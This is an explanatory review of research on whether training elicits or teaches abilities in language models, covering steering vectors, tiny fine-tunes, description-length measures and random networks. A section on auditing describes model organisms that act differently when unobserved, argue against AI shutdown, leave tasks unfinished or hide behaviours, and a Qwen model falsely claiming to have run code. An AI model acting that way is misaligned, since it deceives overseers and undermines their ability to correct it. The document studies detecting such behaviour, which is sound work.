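To locate the gain in accuracy from training, Zhang and colleagues ran the 4B base model and its trained version side by side on the same text. They sampled each token from the base model unless the two models' top-ranked tokens differed, in which case they used the trained model's token. The trained model supplied only about 4 per cent of the tokens, but this recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain.

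| Procedure on the 120 AIME problems | Accuracy, one attempt (%) |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 |
| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5 |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2 |
| Same start, with the base model's own preferred token at disagreements | 14.7 |
| Trained model's token at disagreements | 18.4 |
| Trained model | 19.3 |

The trained model nearly always began with "Alright". Forcing the base model to begin with that word recovered 35 per cent of the gain from training. This result may be fragile, because forcing "Alright, I" instead gave an accuracy of only 11.6 per cent, and the base model's score varied by about 2 points from run to run.

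The trained model also wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per reply, usually to pause and check something, while the base model wrote it 0.3 times. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule cut the base model's accuracy by more than half, so the word helps only in the right places. In successful replies to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, about three-quarters of the trained model's substitutions were ordinary changes of wording rather than words like "Wait".

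A small share of substituted tokens can still have a large effect, because the base model builds on each one as it continues the text. Replies with the substitutions were nearly twice as long as the base model's own. The base model's 96 per cent share of the tokens is therefore not a measure of its share of the reasoning.

At 256 attempts, the combination of models solved 67.5 per cent of the problems, clearly more than the trained model's 61.4. The trained model's choices can therefore be useful on problems that it rarely solves by itself. The combination's lead over the base model was less certain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from just below zero to almost 11 points, so Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the combination found solutions the base model could not find.

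They also tested whether the gain comes from sharpening, which makes a model's likely replies even more likely. They raised the probability of each reply to the fourth power and rescaled the results. This brought no consistent gain on AIME and recovered only 18 to 27 per cent of the gain on MATH-500, an easier set of problems.

This is compatible with the idea that training makes rare successes common, because training on rewards uses information about which answers are right and sharpening does not. Suppose that a particular correct reply has a probability of 1 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent. Sharpening by the fourth power favours whatever was already common, so it changes the ratio of correct to wrong from 1:20 to 1:160,000. Rewards of the strength used in the cipher example would instead make the correct reply about 1,100 times as likely as the wrong one.

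### Training a steering vector to reason

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, froze a model's weights and trained only a steering vector, which they added to the residual stream at one layer, using rewards for correct mathematics answers. For many choices of layer, this recovered a substantial part of the gain from training the whole model.

In Qwen2.5-Math 7B, a vector at the last layer closed more than half the gap. No later layer can process this vector, so it can only make certain tokens more or less likely. It mainly made the model start its reply with "To". When Sinii and colleagues put "To" at the end of the prompt instead of using the vector, the base model's accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. This is probably because "To" often begins a worked solution, as in "To find the total, we add...". The word itself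 contains no mathematics, so this part of the gain comes from eliciting an ability the model already had.

The effect was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, where the favoured first word was "Step". When the software always picked the most probable token, adding "Step" to the prompt worked better than the last-layer vector.

Vectors at earlier layers changed more than the first word. A vector placed just before Qwen's last layer worked mostly through that layer's MLP. It made the model more likely to write words about procedure, such as "calculations" instead of "solution", as well as line breaks and the marks that begin Python comments.

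Sinii and colleagues then moved vectors between related models, this time using one vector at every layer. Vectors from the base version of Qwen2.5 1.5B gave the chat version 94 per cent of the gain it got from its own vectors. For the 7B models the figure was 55 per cent, and vectors from the mathematics version made the 7B chat model worse. Some of the directions therefore still work after further training, but they are not interchangeable.

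### A base model with borrowed timing

If a base model can already check its work and try another approach, reasoning training might mainly teach it when to do so. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* with a hybrid in which the base model writes the text and a reasoning (or "thinking") model determines when to steer it.

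They first sorted the sentences in the thinking model's solutions into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting up a smaller problem. They identified these categories from the activations, using a small sparse autoencoder. They then trained one steering vector for each category in the base model, and a small network to set the steering strength.

To produce an answer, the hybrid runs both models on the same text. If both rank the same next token highest, the hybrid writes it. Otherwise, the thinking model's activations determine the category, and the hybrid adds that category's vector to the base model's activations for the next token. The table gives the gap recovered on three sets of mathematics problems for six of the nine pairs of models.

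| Base model | Training of the thinking model | GSM8K | MATH500 | Hendrycks-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 83.0% | 95.3% | 107.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Reinforcement learning | 87.8% | 49.7% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Reinforcement learning | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Distillation | −3.4% | 1.2% | −5.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Distillation | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% |
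| Qwen2.5 32B | Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% |

In the current version of the paper, the hybrids recover on average about 76 per cent of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning and 11 per cent for distilled ones. The 11 per cent matches the detailed results only if it includes the model that had both kinds of training. The four purely distilled models average about 8 per cent. Of the models in the 76 per cent average, the two larger ones recover only about half the gap on the harder problems.

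Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already knows, while distillation gives it new ones. The two 32B models are the fairest comparison because they started from the same base and reached similar scores. Controls show that the vectors matter too. In two of the pairs, random vectors of the same length made the base model worse, and steering with a randomly chosen category recovered only 20 to 28 per cent of the gap, compared with about 77 per cent for the full method.

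The main objection is that training adjusted the vector and its strength to make the base model predict the thinking model's next token wherever the two models disagreed. The vectors were therefore a small distillation of the thinking model, not purely a record of what the base model could do. Zhang and colleagues had recovered most of a similar gain by copying the trained model's tokens at disagreements, and the hybrid may partly do the same thing indirectly.

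The vectors could not have stored the answers to hundreds of new problems, because there were at most 15 of them. The same method also failed on most of the distilled models, so training on a thinking model's tokens does not guarantee success. But Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the failures might reflect a weakness in how they found the vectors, in which case low recovery would not show that distillation had taught new steps.

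The thinking model also helps throughout, using the whole solution so far to signal where to intervene and with what, which may require understanding the problem. The hybrid shows that a base model can carry out many of the steps when something else controls their timing, but not that the base model could learn or produce that timing by itself. Good timing may be a large part of being able to reason.

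The base models' scores may also understate their ability. Qwen2.5 32B scored 69.5 per cent on GSM8K, below the 7B model's 71.5 and the 14B model's 77.3. A larger model in the same family should not be worse at school mathematics, so the prompt or the length limit probably lowered its score. A better prompt might therefore have removed some of the gap that the hybrid closed. A stronger test would derive the vectors from the base model's own activations and give the base model worked examples and repeated attempts.

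### Backtracking and an old representation

A vector for backtracking, one kind of reasoning step, can be derived from the base model's own activations. Backtracking means abandoning a line of thought and trying another, often after a word such as "Wait". *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies backtracking in Llama 3.1 8B and a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

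They ran solutions written by the distilled model through the base model. They averaged the base model's activations shortly before the points where the solutions backtracked, and subtracted the average over all the solutions. Activations from 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking worked best, usually around the start of the preceding sentence. Adding the resulting vector to the distilled model's activations made it backtrack much more often. A vector computed from the distilled model's own activations was about as effective, and the two vectors were similar (cosine similarity of about 0.74).

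The direction existed before the distillation, but the vectors made only the distilled model backtrack. Ward and colleagues infer that training connected an existing representation to a new behaviour. They found that the vector did not directly raise the probability of words such as "Wait", so it probably represents something more abstract, perhaps a sign that the current approach is going badly.

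Part of the mechanism for backtracking was already in the base model, because a vector taken from that model produced backtracking in the distilled one. The same vector did not produce backtracking in the base model, so training seems to have added another part instead of only turning on a complete behavioural mode.

This conclusion is still tentative. Llama could play some public figures when prompted but not when steered, so a failure to steer is weak evidence that an ability is missing. Ward and colleagues measured backtracking mainly by counting "wait" and "hmm", so they could have missed cases where the base model changed its approach without using those words. The direction was also active in many places where the distilled model did not backtrack, which suggests that it is only one of several signals for backtracking. The experiment covered only one pair of models. Venhoff and colleagues'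 hybrid recovered almost nothing on that pair, as one would expect if distillation had changed how the model uses its representations. The steering experiment might turn out differently in a model trained by reinforcement learning.

### Thirteen numbers and the answer format

A very small change to the weights can also raise a score. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, developed TinyLoRA, a form of LoRA that can train as little as one number. It replaces a weight matrix $W$ with

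$$W + v_1 M_1 + v_2 M_2 + \dots + v_u M_u$$

Each $M_i$ is a fixed, randomly chosen matrix that mixes the strongest directions in $W$. Training changes only the numbers $v_1$ to $v_u$, which many weight matrices can share. With 13 of these numbers, training can adjust weights throughout the network, but only by combining 13 changes that Morris and colleagues fixed beforehand.

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, a chat model, on GSM8K and report an accuracy of 76 per cent before training. Reinforcement learning that adjusted only 13 parameters raised it to 91 per cent, while supervised training of the same number on worked solutions raised it to 83 per cent. With 120 parameters, the results were 95 and 84 per cent. They suggest that reinforcement learning needs fewer parameters because rewards show only what matters for success, whereas a worked solution also contains many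 details of wording that the model is trained to reproduce.

They also theorize that so small a change could work because the model may already have the knowledge to solve the problems and may only need to change its style, for example by giving longer answers. The number of trained values can't settle this, because it doesn't measure how much the model must be taught.

The size of the gain is uncertain too. A table in the same paper shows the untrained 7B model scoring 88.2 per cent on GSM8K and the smaller 3B model scoring 76.0. In that table, training 13 numbers raises the 7B model's score to 91.8 per cent, a gain of less than 4 points, and training all its weights raises it to 91.7.

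Either the 76 per cent is a mistake or the two figures come from different tests of the same model. The second is possible because the table's scores for untrained models come from other researchers, and its trained models used a different procedure. But in that case, a change in how researchers prompted or marked the model raised the score by 12 points, most of the 15-point gain attributed to reinforcement learning. The model that had supervised training of 13 numbers also scored 83 per cent, lower than the untrained model's score in the table.

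Answer format is an obvious possible explanation, because Morris and colleagues rewarded only answers that matched exactly. Thirteen numbers might well be enough to make the model use the expected format.

Format is less likely to explain the whole gain on harder problems. Across six problem sets, training 13 parameters raised average accuracy from 40.3 to 50.1 per cent, and training all the weights raised it to 55.2 per cent. On AMC23, another mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 30.0 to 54.5 per cent. But these comparisons also use the borrowed scores for the untrained model, so differences in prompts could account for some of the gain.

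Marking each answer both strictly and leniently helps to separate format from reasoning. Strict marking requires the expected format, while lenient marking accepts a correct result in any format. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* concludes from such a comparison that short training mostly fixed the format. Over another 2,000 training steps, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent, and strict accuracy reached the same level. Better formatting can't explain that rise of about 11 points in lenient accuracy, but repeated sampling would be needed to check whether the base model could already solve the additional problems.

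## How much must a model be taught before an ability appears?

Training only 13 numbers limits how much a network can learn, but doesn't measure how much it learned. Donoway and colleagues propose measuring that amount in bits. A few bits may be enough if the network already has an ability and fine-tuning only has to indicate which ability to use, but it should take far more if the training examples have to supply the ability.

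The amount of training also matters for safety, because people with little money or data can bring out a dangerous ability if it takes only a few examples. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two common ways to find out what a model can do: prompting a version trained only to be helpful, and fine-tuning the model on the dangerous task. When a model scores high after fine-tuning, it is unclear how much of the ability came from the fine-tuning.

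### Excess description length

The measure starts from the model's loss on the label, or right answer, for each training question. If the model gives the label a probability $p$, the loss is $-\log_2 p$ bits. The loss is 2 bits when the probability is 1/4, 1 bit when it is 1/2, and 0 when it is 1.

The model sees the examples one at a time. For each example, the researchers record the loss before the model trains on it. When all training is over, they measure the average loss on new examples from the same source. The excess description length, or EDL, is

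$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - n L_{\text{test}}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on label $i$ before the update, $n$ is the number of training examples and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the final loss on new ones. Suppose that the losses on four examples are 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 bits and the final test loss is 0.5. The losses add up to 4 bits, and subtracting four times 0.5 leaves an EDL of 2 bits. The first example contributed 1.5 of these, the second 0.5, and the other two nothing. The subtraction removes the uncertainty that remains after training, for instance because some questions have several good answers.

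Donoway and colleagues explain the name by imagining two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of the model and the same training program. Both know the questions, but only Alice knows the labels. She sends Bob each label in a code based on the model's current predictions, which uses few bits for labels the model rates as probable and many for those it rates as improbable. Both then train on the label, which keeps their copies identical. Bob ends up with the trained model without Alice sending its weights, which might have taken billions of bits. The length of her message is the sum of the losses, and EDL is the part of that length that improved the model's predictions on new questions.

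Suppose another model also starts with a loss of 2 bits, but its loss falls by only 0.0015 with each example, reaching 0.5 after 1,000. Its losses add up to about 1,251 bits, and subtracting 1,000 times 0.5 leaves an EDL of 751. Both models went from 2 bits to 0.5, so testing them only before and after training would not distinguish them. The table shows each model's EDL in bits if training stops after different numbers of examples, assuming its loss stays at 0.5 once it gets there.

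| Training examples | Fast learner, total | Fast learner, per example | Slow learner, total | Slow learner, per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.004 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.02 | 7.6 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.002 | 751 | 0.75 |
| 4,000 | 2 | 0.0005 | 751 | 0.19 |

As the training set grows, EDL per example falls from the start for the fast learner. For the slow learner, it rises while the model is still learning and then falls. Donoway and colleagues expect the first pattern when training elicits an ability and the second when it teaches one.

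They attribute the rise partly to abilities with many components. If a model has to memorise the 100 products from 1 × 1 to 10 × 10, and each example shows one at random, it will need about 519 examples on average to see them all. Until then, it fails on the products it hasn't seen.

A small EDL suggests elicitation only if performance has also improved a lot. The first row of the table shows why. After four examples, the slow learner has absorbed less than the fast one because it has hardly learned anything.

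### Random labels, decisive examples and formats

The same paper includes invented cases that clarify what EDL measures. In one, each label is picked at random from four letters, so each takes 2 bits to encode and 1,000 take 2,000 bits. The model may memorise all of them over repeated passes, but it still can't predict new random letters, so its test loss stays at 2 bits and its EDL is zero. Memorising can also make a model overconfident on new examples, which raises the test loss and makes EDL negative. Shuffled labels are therefore a useful control, because an EDL that stays well above zero would mean something is wrong with the measurement.

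One example can settle which rule a model should follow. Suppose the model assigns equal probability to 1,024 rules, and only one of them gives the answer "yes" to a certain question. The model then gives "yes" a probability of 1 in 1,024. If "yes" is right, the loss is 10 bits and only that rule remains, so a single yes-or-no answer has supplied 10 bits of information.

Donoway and colleagues go further and claim that the mutual information between a label and the rule (the average amount the label reveals about the rule) can exceed the label's entropy (its average uncertainty). This is wrong, because mutual information can never exceed the entropy of either variable. In the example, the mutual information is only about 0.01 bits, because the answer is nearly always "no", which eliminates just one rule.

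Their argument about elicitation still holds, because an individual label can carry many bits if it is surprising. If a model can already respond to a task in eight equally likely ways, 3 bits are enough to specify which one the user wants. A label that is a whole worked solution, like those used to unlock the password-locked models of Greenblatt and colleagues, can carry many more.

EDL can also miss an ability that the test questions rarely require. If fine-tuning teaches a rule that saves 1 bit on one question in a hundred, the average saving is 0.01 bits per question, so EDL would barely register the rule even if it were entirely new and dangerous. Someone investigating a particular ability should therefore draw both the training and test examples from questions that require it.

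Answer formats cause the opposite problem. Suppose every label begins with "The answer is" and the untrained model's total loss on those words is 12 bits. The first few examples eliminate most of that loss, so EDL per example starts high and then falls, as it would if training were eliciting an ability. Yet the model may need thousands more examples to learn to answer correctly, and EDL per example may rise again as it learns. The paper recommends scoring only the answer tokens.

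### The same task, taught and elicited

*Bits That Count* (2026) reports the experiments that go with this theory. They cover several families of models and tasks, including arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. When a model already had an ability, a few bits in a single example were often enough for it to reach a large part of its best performance. Teaching a new ability to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

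This comparison would be circular if the only evidence that a model already had an ability was that it needed few bits. The most informative experiment therefore created the difference. As Donoway and colleagues summarise it, the researchers chose a task the model would otherwise have had to be taught and first gave it a related skill, such as multiplication written with operator symbols. This reduced the information the model needed for the target task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. It also reversed the pattern in EDL per example, which now fell as the amount of data grew. Shuffling the labels reduced EDL to nearly zero.

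The target task was the same with and without the earlier lesson, so its difficulty cannot explain the result. But the lesson might have helped more generally, by training the model to handle numbers and give short, exact answers. A useful control would be a model given an equally long lesson in something else, such as addition. If that model still needed to absorb many bits, the reduction came from learning to multiply.

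Some new abilities also take very few bits to describe. Most of the models that learned to win at noughts and crosses from one demonstration only had to repeat a few moves. A model that understands ciphers that shift every letter a fixed distance along the alphabet needs less than 5 bits to identify which of the 25 distances a message uses. Whether those bits elicit an ability or teach one is partly a matter of definition. A low EDL shows that the training supplied little information, which may be because the network already had most of the ability or because there was little to learn.

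EDL also depends on the training algorithm. Suppose the fast learner from the table trains with a much lower learning rate, and its loss now takes 40 examples to fall steadily from 2 bits to 0.5. Its EDL rises from 2 bits to about 31, although the network started with the same abilities. Donoway and colleagues consider this dependence legitimate because some algorithms extract information from examples more efficiently. They advise using the same algorithm throughout a comparison. That helps, but one learning rate may suit some models better than others. A difference of a few bits, or even a factor of ten, is hard to interpret unless it persists across several reasonable settings.

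The theory also covers only training on labelled examples. It would need extending before it could measure how much a model learns from rewards, so it does not yet apply to most of the dispute about reasoning training.

### How few trained parameters are enough?

Limiting the number of parameters that training can change limits how much information it can store in the model. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper with Donoway as first author, used this limit to study elicitation. The researchers trained only randomly chosen parameters and measured how much of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one this recovered. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95 per cent.

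A hundred 16-bit numbers hold at most 1,600 bits, or about 200 characters of plain text. The researchers chose the parameters at random, so the choice contained no information about the task. The answers to a large and varied test would not fit in 1,600 bits, so the model must already have had most of what it needed.

However, "up to half" describes the most favourable cases. Part of the gap may come from answer format, as may have happened when researchers trained only 13 numbers.

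A logistic (S-shaped) curve fitted the relation between the number of trained parameters and the share of the gap recovered, with no point at which the ability suddenly appeared. How many parameters are enough therefore depends on how much of the gap one wants to recover. The paper's numbers are upper limits on how many are needed, since a better choice of parameters might recover the same share with fewer.

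*Sparsity May Be All You Need* found that training randomly chosen parameters of a model was competitive with LoRA when both methods trained a similar number of parameters. This suggests that choosing parameters at random need not hurt performance much.

The number of changed weights is a poor guide to how much a model has stored when training also chooses which weights to change. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Reasoning and Adaptation* (2026) reports that setting fewer than 0.05 per cent of a model's weights to zero, with the rest unchanged, matched full fine-tuning in the largest models tested. This held for training on rewards, worked examples and a form of distillation. The method also preserved accuracy on earlier tasks better than full fine-tuning did.

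The result of deleting weights suggests that the model already contained most of what it needed, but the small percentage deleted does not rule out that training taught the model something. In a model with 8 billion weights, 0.05 per cent is 4 million, and specifying which 4 million to delete takes tens of millions of bits. The list of deletions could therefore hold far more information than a hundred random parameters.

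Donoway and colleagues also divide EDL by the number of trained parameters. They report that LoRA starts to do worse than full fine-tuning above a certain number of bits per parameter, which is about 0.01 to 0.1 for elicited abilities and more than 1 for taught ones.

Suppose that eliciting one ability takes 20 bits and teaching another takes 200,000. At those thresholds, LoRA would need about 200 to 2,000 parameters for the first and up to 200,000 for the second. Elicitation needs far fewer parameters in total but more per bit. The paper suggests that elicitation has a lower threshold because there is little new structure to store, but this explains the small total better than the low threshold. The paper leaves the theoretical basis open.

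In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) trained models on controlled collections of facts, such as the capital of the United States, and found that a model can store at most about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. The threshold for teaching is similar, as one would expect if LoRA were running out of storage capacity. The comparison is rough, because one figure measures stored facts and the other measures improved predictions. But the threshold for elicitation is at least 20 times lower than 2 bits per parameter, so a lack of capacity is unlikely to limit LoRA there.

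### Testing for a behaviour instead of an ability

A model can have an ability it rarely uses. For example, most large chat models could write an angry reply, but some might do so only in situations nobody has thought to test. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) look for such behaviours by measuring how readily a model learns to show them in every situation.

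They fine-tune the model on a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, updating only a randomly chosen share of the trainable parameters. In most of the experiments, training lasts 100 steps. A judge model then scores the replies to new prompts for the behaviour. The main measure is

$$R_p = \frac{\text{score after training a share } p \text{ of the parameters}}{\text{score after training all of them}}$$

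The value should be higher if the model already shows the behaviour in some context. This difference should appear when training an intermediate share of a LoRA adapter's parameters, since training all of them tends to teach the behaviour to any model and training too few teaches it to none. Across the experiments, the useful range was 3 to 25 per cent.

For models of this size, that is still millions of numbers, far more than the 10 to 100 parameters that recovered up to half the gap in the earlier work. A simple behaviour should fit into them easily, so the restriction probably works by slowing training, which makes a head start visible.

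The first experiment used model organisms made from Qwen3 8B. Kane and colleagues trained five models to misbehave only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the replies. Each had a different fault:

- agreeing with flawed reasoning
- ignoring a danger that the user had mentioned
- leaving a task unfinished
- arguing against the shutdown of an AI system
- recommending quick gratification over a better long-term choice.

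Each model with a hidden fault had a matched control, trained on the same user prompts but always with good replies. The fine-tuning examples did not include the trigger. When the researchers trained 5 per cent of the parameters, every model with a hidden fault learned to show it more than its control did. For most faults, the difference was greatest with 3 to 10 per cent of the parameters trained, but for unfinished tasks it was greatest with 10 to 50 per cent.

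Ten other ways of exposing the faults had failed to separate the same models from their controls. These included starting the model's reply with a confession for it to complete, and having it continue a text about an assistant's known faults. The judge counted a success when the model acknowledged, described or explained the fault, so the result shows that the faults were hard to discover by asking about them. An auditor who had told the models that nobody was checking their replies would probably have seen the misbehaviour itself.

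The controls may also have resisted the new examples more than an ordinary model would, because their training had consistently rewarded the good behaviour, even when the prompt said that nobody would review the replies. Kane and colleagues avoided this problem in a second comparison by training each of the five faulty models on examples of all five faults. With 5 per cent of the parameters, four of the models recovered nearly all of their own fault but not the others. None of the five learned much about leaving tasks unfinished, not even the model that already did so in secret.

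### Examples that only resemble the behaviour

An auditor will rarely have examples that match a hidden behaviour exactly. Kane and colleagues therefore tested related but inexact examples on models from AuditBench, which other researchers had built by giving Qwen3 14B hidden behaviours and training it not to admit to them. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation when a user discussed particular laws, and its fine-tuning examples dismissed safety checks and called for the rapid release of advanced AI. Another withheld help that might harm animals, and its examples replaced meat dishes with vegan ones.

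The method separated all seven tested models from the original Qwen3 14B, most clearly at 10 to 20 per cent of the parameters. The researchers had selected these seven from 13 by criteria set in advance, keeping only models that showed the trained behaviour in more than half of their replies to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model. The seven were therefore the easier cases. The models screened out included some trained to flatter users, promote themselves or subtly favour Russian interests, which are the kinds of behaviour an auditor would find hardest to spot.

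The AuditBench models had all been through extra fine-tuning, but the control, the original Qwen3 14B, had not. If that fine-tuning made them quicker to change in general, they would appear to have a head start on any behaviour the researchers chose. Training each model on the other models' examples, as in the earlier experiment, would test this.

### Distress in Gemma and invented results in Qwen

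Nobody deliberately gave the last two models their hidden behaviours. Google's Gemma 3 27B tends to express apparent distress after several exchanges with a user. Qwen3.6 35B sometimes claims to have run code when it has no means of doing so. Other researchers had used a large automated search to find the prompts that cause this. The same search found no prompts that made Qwen lash out at users in about a million attempts, and none that made it recommend hard drugs in about 920,000.

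Kane and colleagues fine-tuned each model on its known behaviour and on two others for comparison. The table shows the judge's score out of 100 before training, $R_p$ after training 5 per cent of the parameters, and the share of parameters trained when each behaviour first appeared.

| Model and behaviour | Score before training | $R_p$ at 5% | First appeared at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, apparent distress | 15 | 0.89 | Already present |
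| Gemma, answering in Greek | 0 | 0.00 | 10% |
| Gemma, constant references to birds | 0 | 0.00 | 15% |
| Qwen, claiming to have run code | At most 1 | 0.64 | 5% or less |
| Qwen, lashing out | At most 1 | 0.00 | 10% |
| Qwen, recommending hard drugs | At most 1 | 0.00 | 15% |

The Greek examples show the difference between a behaviour and an ability. Gemma could not have learned Greek from 450 replies, so it must already have been able to write the language. But it had no tendency to use Greek when a user wrote in English, and producing that tendency took more training than producing distress did.

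Gemma's 0.89 overstates the effect of training because $R_p$ does not subtract the starting score. Gemma scored 15 at the start and 39 after full fine-tuning, so its $R_p$ would have been about 0.38 with no training. Training 5 per cent of the parameters raised the score to 35, which recovers about 83 per cent of the gap between 15 and 39. However, full fine-tuning had reached 61 after 20 steps before falling back to 39, and measured against that peak, the gap recovered is only about 43 per cent. This is still far more than for Greek or birds, which stayed near zero.

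Gemma also differed from two models of similar size that are not known for distress, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B. In this comparison, Gemma needed 15 to 25 per cent of the parameters to match the distress it showed after full fine-tuning, while the other two did not reach their own fully fine-tuned levels even at 25 per cent.

The Qwen result has a cleaner baseline, because all three behaviours were almost absent before training. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 0.64 runs from 0.50 to 0.78. Lashing out reached only 0.24 even at 10 per cent of the parameters, and recommending drugs reached only 0.11 at 15 per cent. The ranking agrees with the results of the prompt search, which used a different method.

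But the two control behaviours may be harder to learn. A false claim to have run code can appear in an otherwise ordinary, helpful answer, while abuse and advice to take hard drugs go against much of what chat models learn in safety training. The examples also came from different models. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the false claims, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the rest. A better control would be another small dishonesty in a helpful answer that an equally thorough search had failed to find in Qwen. It would also help to use the same examples to train a second model that never claims to have run code, just as the comparison with other models helped for Gemma.

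### Could an auditor rely on it?

An auditor would have to choose the share of parameters to train, the learning rate and the number of steps without knowing the right answer. The share that worked best varied between behaviours and models, and a higher learning rate might make training 5 per cent of the parameters have the same effect as training 25 per cent. To avoid picking out chance differences, auditors could fix the settings beforehand by testing them on models whose behaviour they already know.

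Kane and colleagues do not claim to have a reliable auditing tool. They have not measured how often the method raises a false alarm or misses a real behaviour, or compared it with other methods in a realistic audit. The method requires examples of the behaviour, so an auditor can only use it to test suspicions they already have, and nobody knows how closely the examples must resemble what the model does. Even when the result is correct, it does not identify what triggers the behaviour, so the auditor would still have to search through prompts to find the trigger.

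## Can a small change give a network an ability it never had?

When steering or light fine-tuning makes a network good at a task, people often argue that the network must already have had the ability, because one vector or a few thousand trained numbers seems too little to teach it. Networks with random weights are a good test of this argument because they have learned nothing. If a small change can make one of them good at a task, then the small size of a change is not enough to show that the ability was already there.

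### Training only the biases

Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, gave networks random weights, froze them, and trained only the biases (the constants added to each unit's input). Their main theorem covers a network with one hidden layer of $m$ units between input and output:

$$y(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i\,\varphi(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

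Here $w_i$ and $a_i$ are the weights into and out of unit $i$, $b_i$ is its bias, and $\varphi$ is the activation function. The weights are random values between $-R$ and $R$ and stay fixed. The theorem applies to any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs. For any error above zero and any probability below 1, if the layer is wide enough, then with at least that probability some set of biases brings the network within that error of the function on all those inputs.

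The activation function must be continuous, be exactly zero below some threshold, and let an ordinary trained network approximate any such function even if no weight or bias may exceed a limit smaller than $R$. The widely used ReLU function, $\varphi(u) = \max(u, 0)$, meets all three conditions.

The proof starts from a small trained network that already approximates the function, say one with three hidden units. In a wide enough random layer, some units will by chance have nearly the same weights and biases as those three. Every other unit then gets a bias so negative that its input never exceeds the threshold, so it stays off. The remaining units reproduce the small network.

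The biases in this proof only select units, but that doesn't show that the random network had the ability all along. The same layer contains subnetworks for a huge number of other functions, and the biases have to specify the right one. Similarly, a list of all 10,000 four-digit codes includes the code to any four-digit bicycle lock, but picking the right code from the list takes as much information as writing it down.

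The proof gives no useful guide to how wide the layer must be. Williams and colleagues calculate that the layer would need 8.34 trillion units to have a 90 per cent chance of matching a network with one input, three hidden units and one output to within 0.05 on every parameter. The figure is so large because the proof requires three neighbouring units to match all nine parameters at once. If the three units could be anywhere in the layer, about 36,000 would be enough, assuming weights between −1.1 and 1.1, the range that reproduces their figure.

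In practice, tens of thousands of units were enough for simple images. Williams and colleagues built one random network with 32,000 hidden units and trained a separate set of biases for each of seven tasks. The tasks were to classify small pictures of clothing, Japanese characters, and digits in five scripts. The network did about as well as a fully trained one of the same size on every task except the Japanese characters, though it used only 32,000 trained values per task, compared with about 25 million.

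A random network in which only the biases are trained needs more units than a fully trained one. On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, such a network with 10,000 units got 93.4 per cent of the digits right. Williams and colleagues note that a fully trained network can shrink from 10,000 units to 100 and keep its performance.

They also trained a mask, which can only switch each unit on or off, on the same random weights. With about 4,500 of the 10,000 units left on, the network reached 91.9 per cent accuracy. The mask contains at most 10,000 bits of information, a little more than a kilobyte. MNIST is an easy test, since even a linear classifier gets about nine digits in ten right, but this network had not learned to recognise digits before the mask was trained.

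### Random transformers

Transformers with random weights can also learn tasks when only some of their parameters are trained. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze the attention and MLP layers at random values. They trained only the embeddings, meaning the vectors that represent tokens and positions at the input, and the matrix that turns the final residual stream into token scores. The table gives the median accuracy of two-layer networks on four tasks. Width is the number of entries in the residual stream.

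| Task | Random layers, width 1,024 | Random layers, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 199 | 100% | 1.3% | 97.2% |
| Recalling the value that followed a marker earlier in the text | 100% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Adding two ten-digit numbers | 100% | 26.6% | 67.5% |
| Checking whether parentheses balance | 100% | 87.3% | 100% |

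The wide random networks did not simply memorise answers. In the first task, Zhong and Andreas tested them on pairs of numbers absent from the training data, and the networks succeeded. The learned embeddings arranged the numbers in a circle, as they do in fully trained networks. When the researchers trained only the output matrix, the network got 47.9 per cent of the training sums right but only 0.4 per cent of the new ones, the pattern expected from memorisation. Success on new questions rules out memorisation, but it does not show that the network had the ability before the intervention.

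Random transformers did much worse when the task required storing many unrelated facts. Zhong and Andreas assigned a random third number to each of 262,144 pairs of numbers and trained networks to recall it. A fully trained network of width 128 recalled 80.5 per cent of the assigned numbers, and the random one recalled 4.5 per cent. The random network had fewer trained values, but it also stored less in each, about 0.4 bits compared with 2.9 in the fully trained network.

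Random transformers had difficulty with language too. On simple children's stories, a random transformer of width 512 with about 10 million trained values predicted text roughly as well as a fully trained one of width 32 with 0.7 million. The random transformer's sentences were mostly grammatical and stayed on topic, but its stories made little sense. Random transformers were also poor at imitating the outputs of other small transformers, and their errors rose sharply as the target's width grew from 12 to 32.

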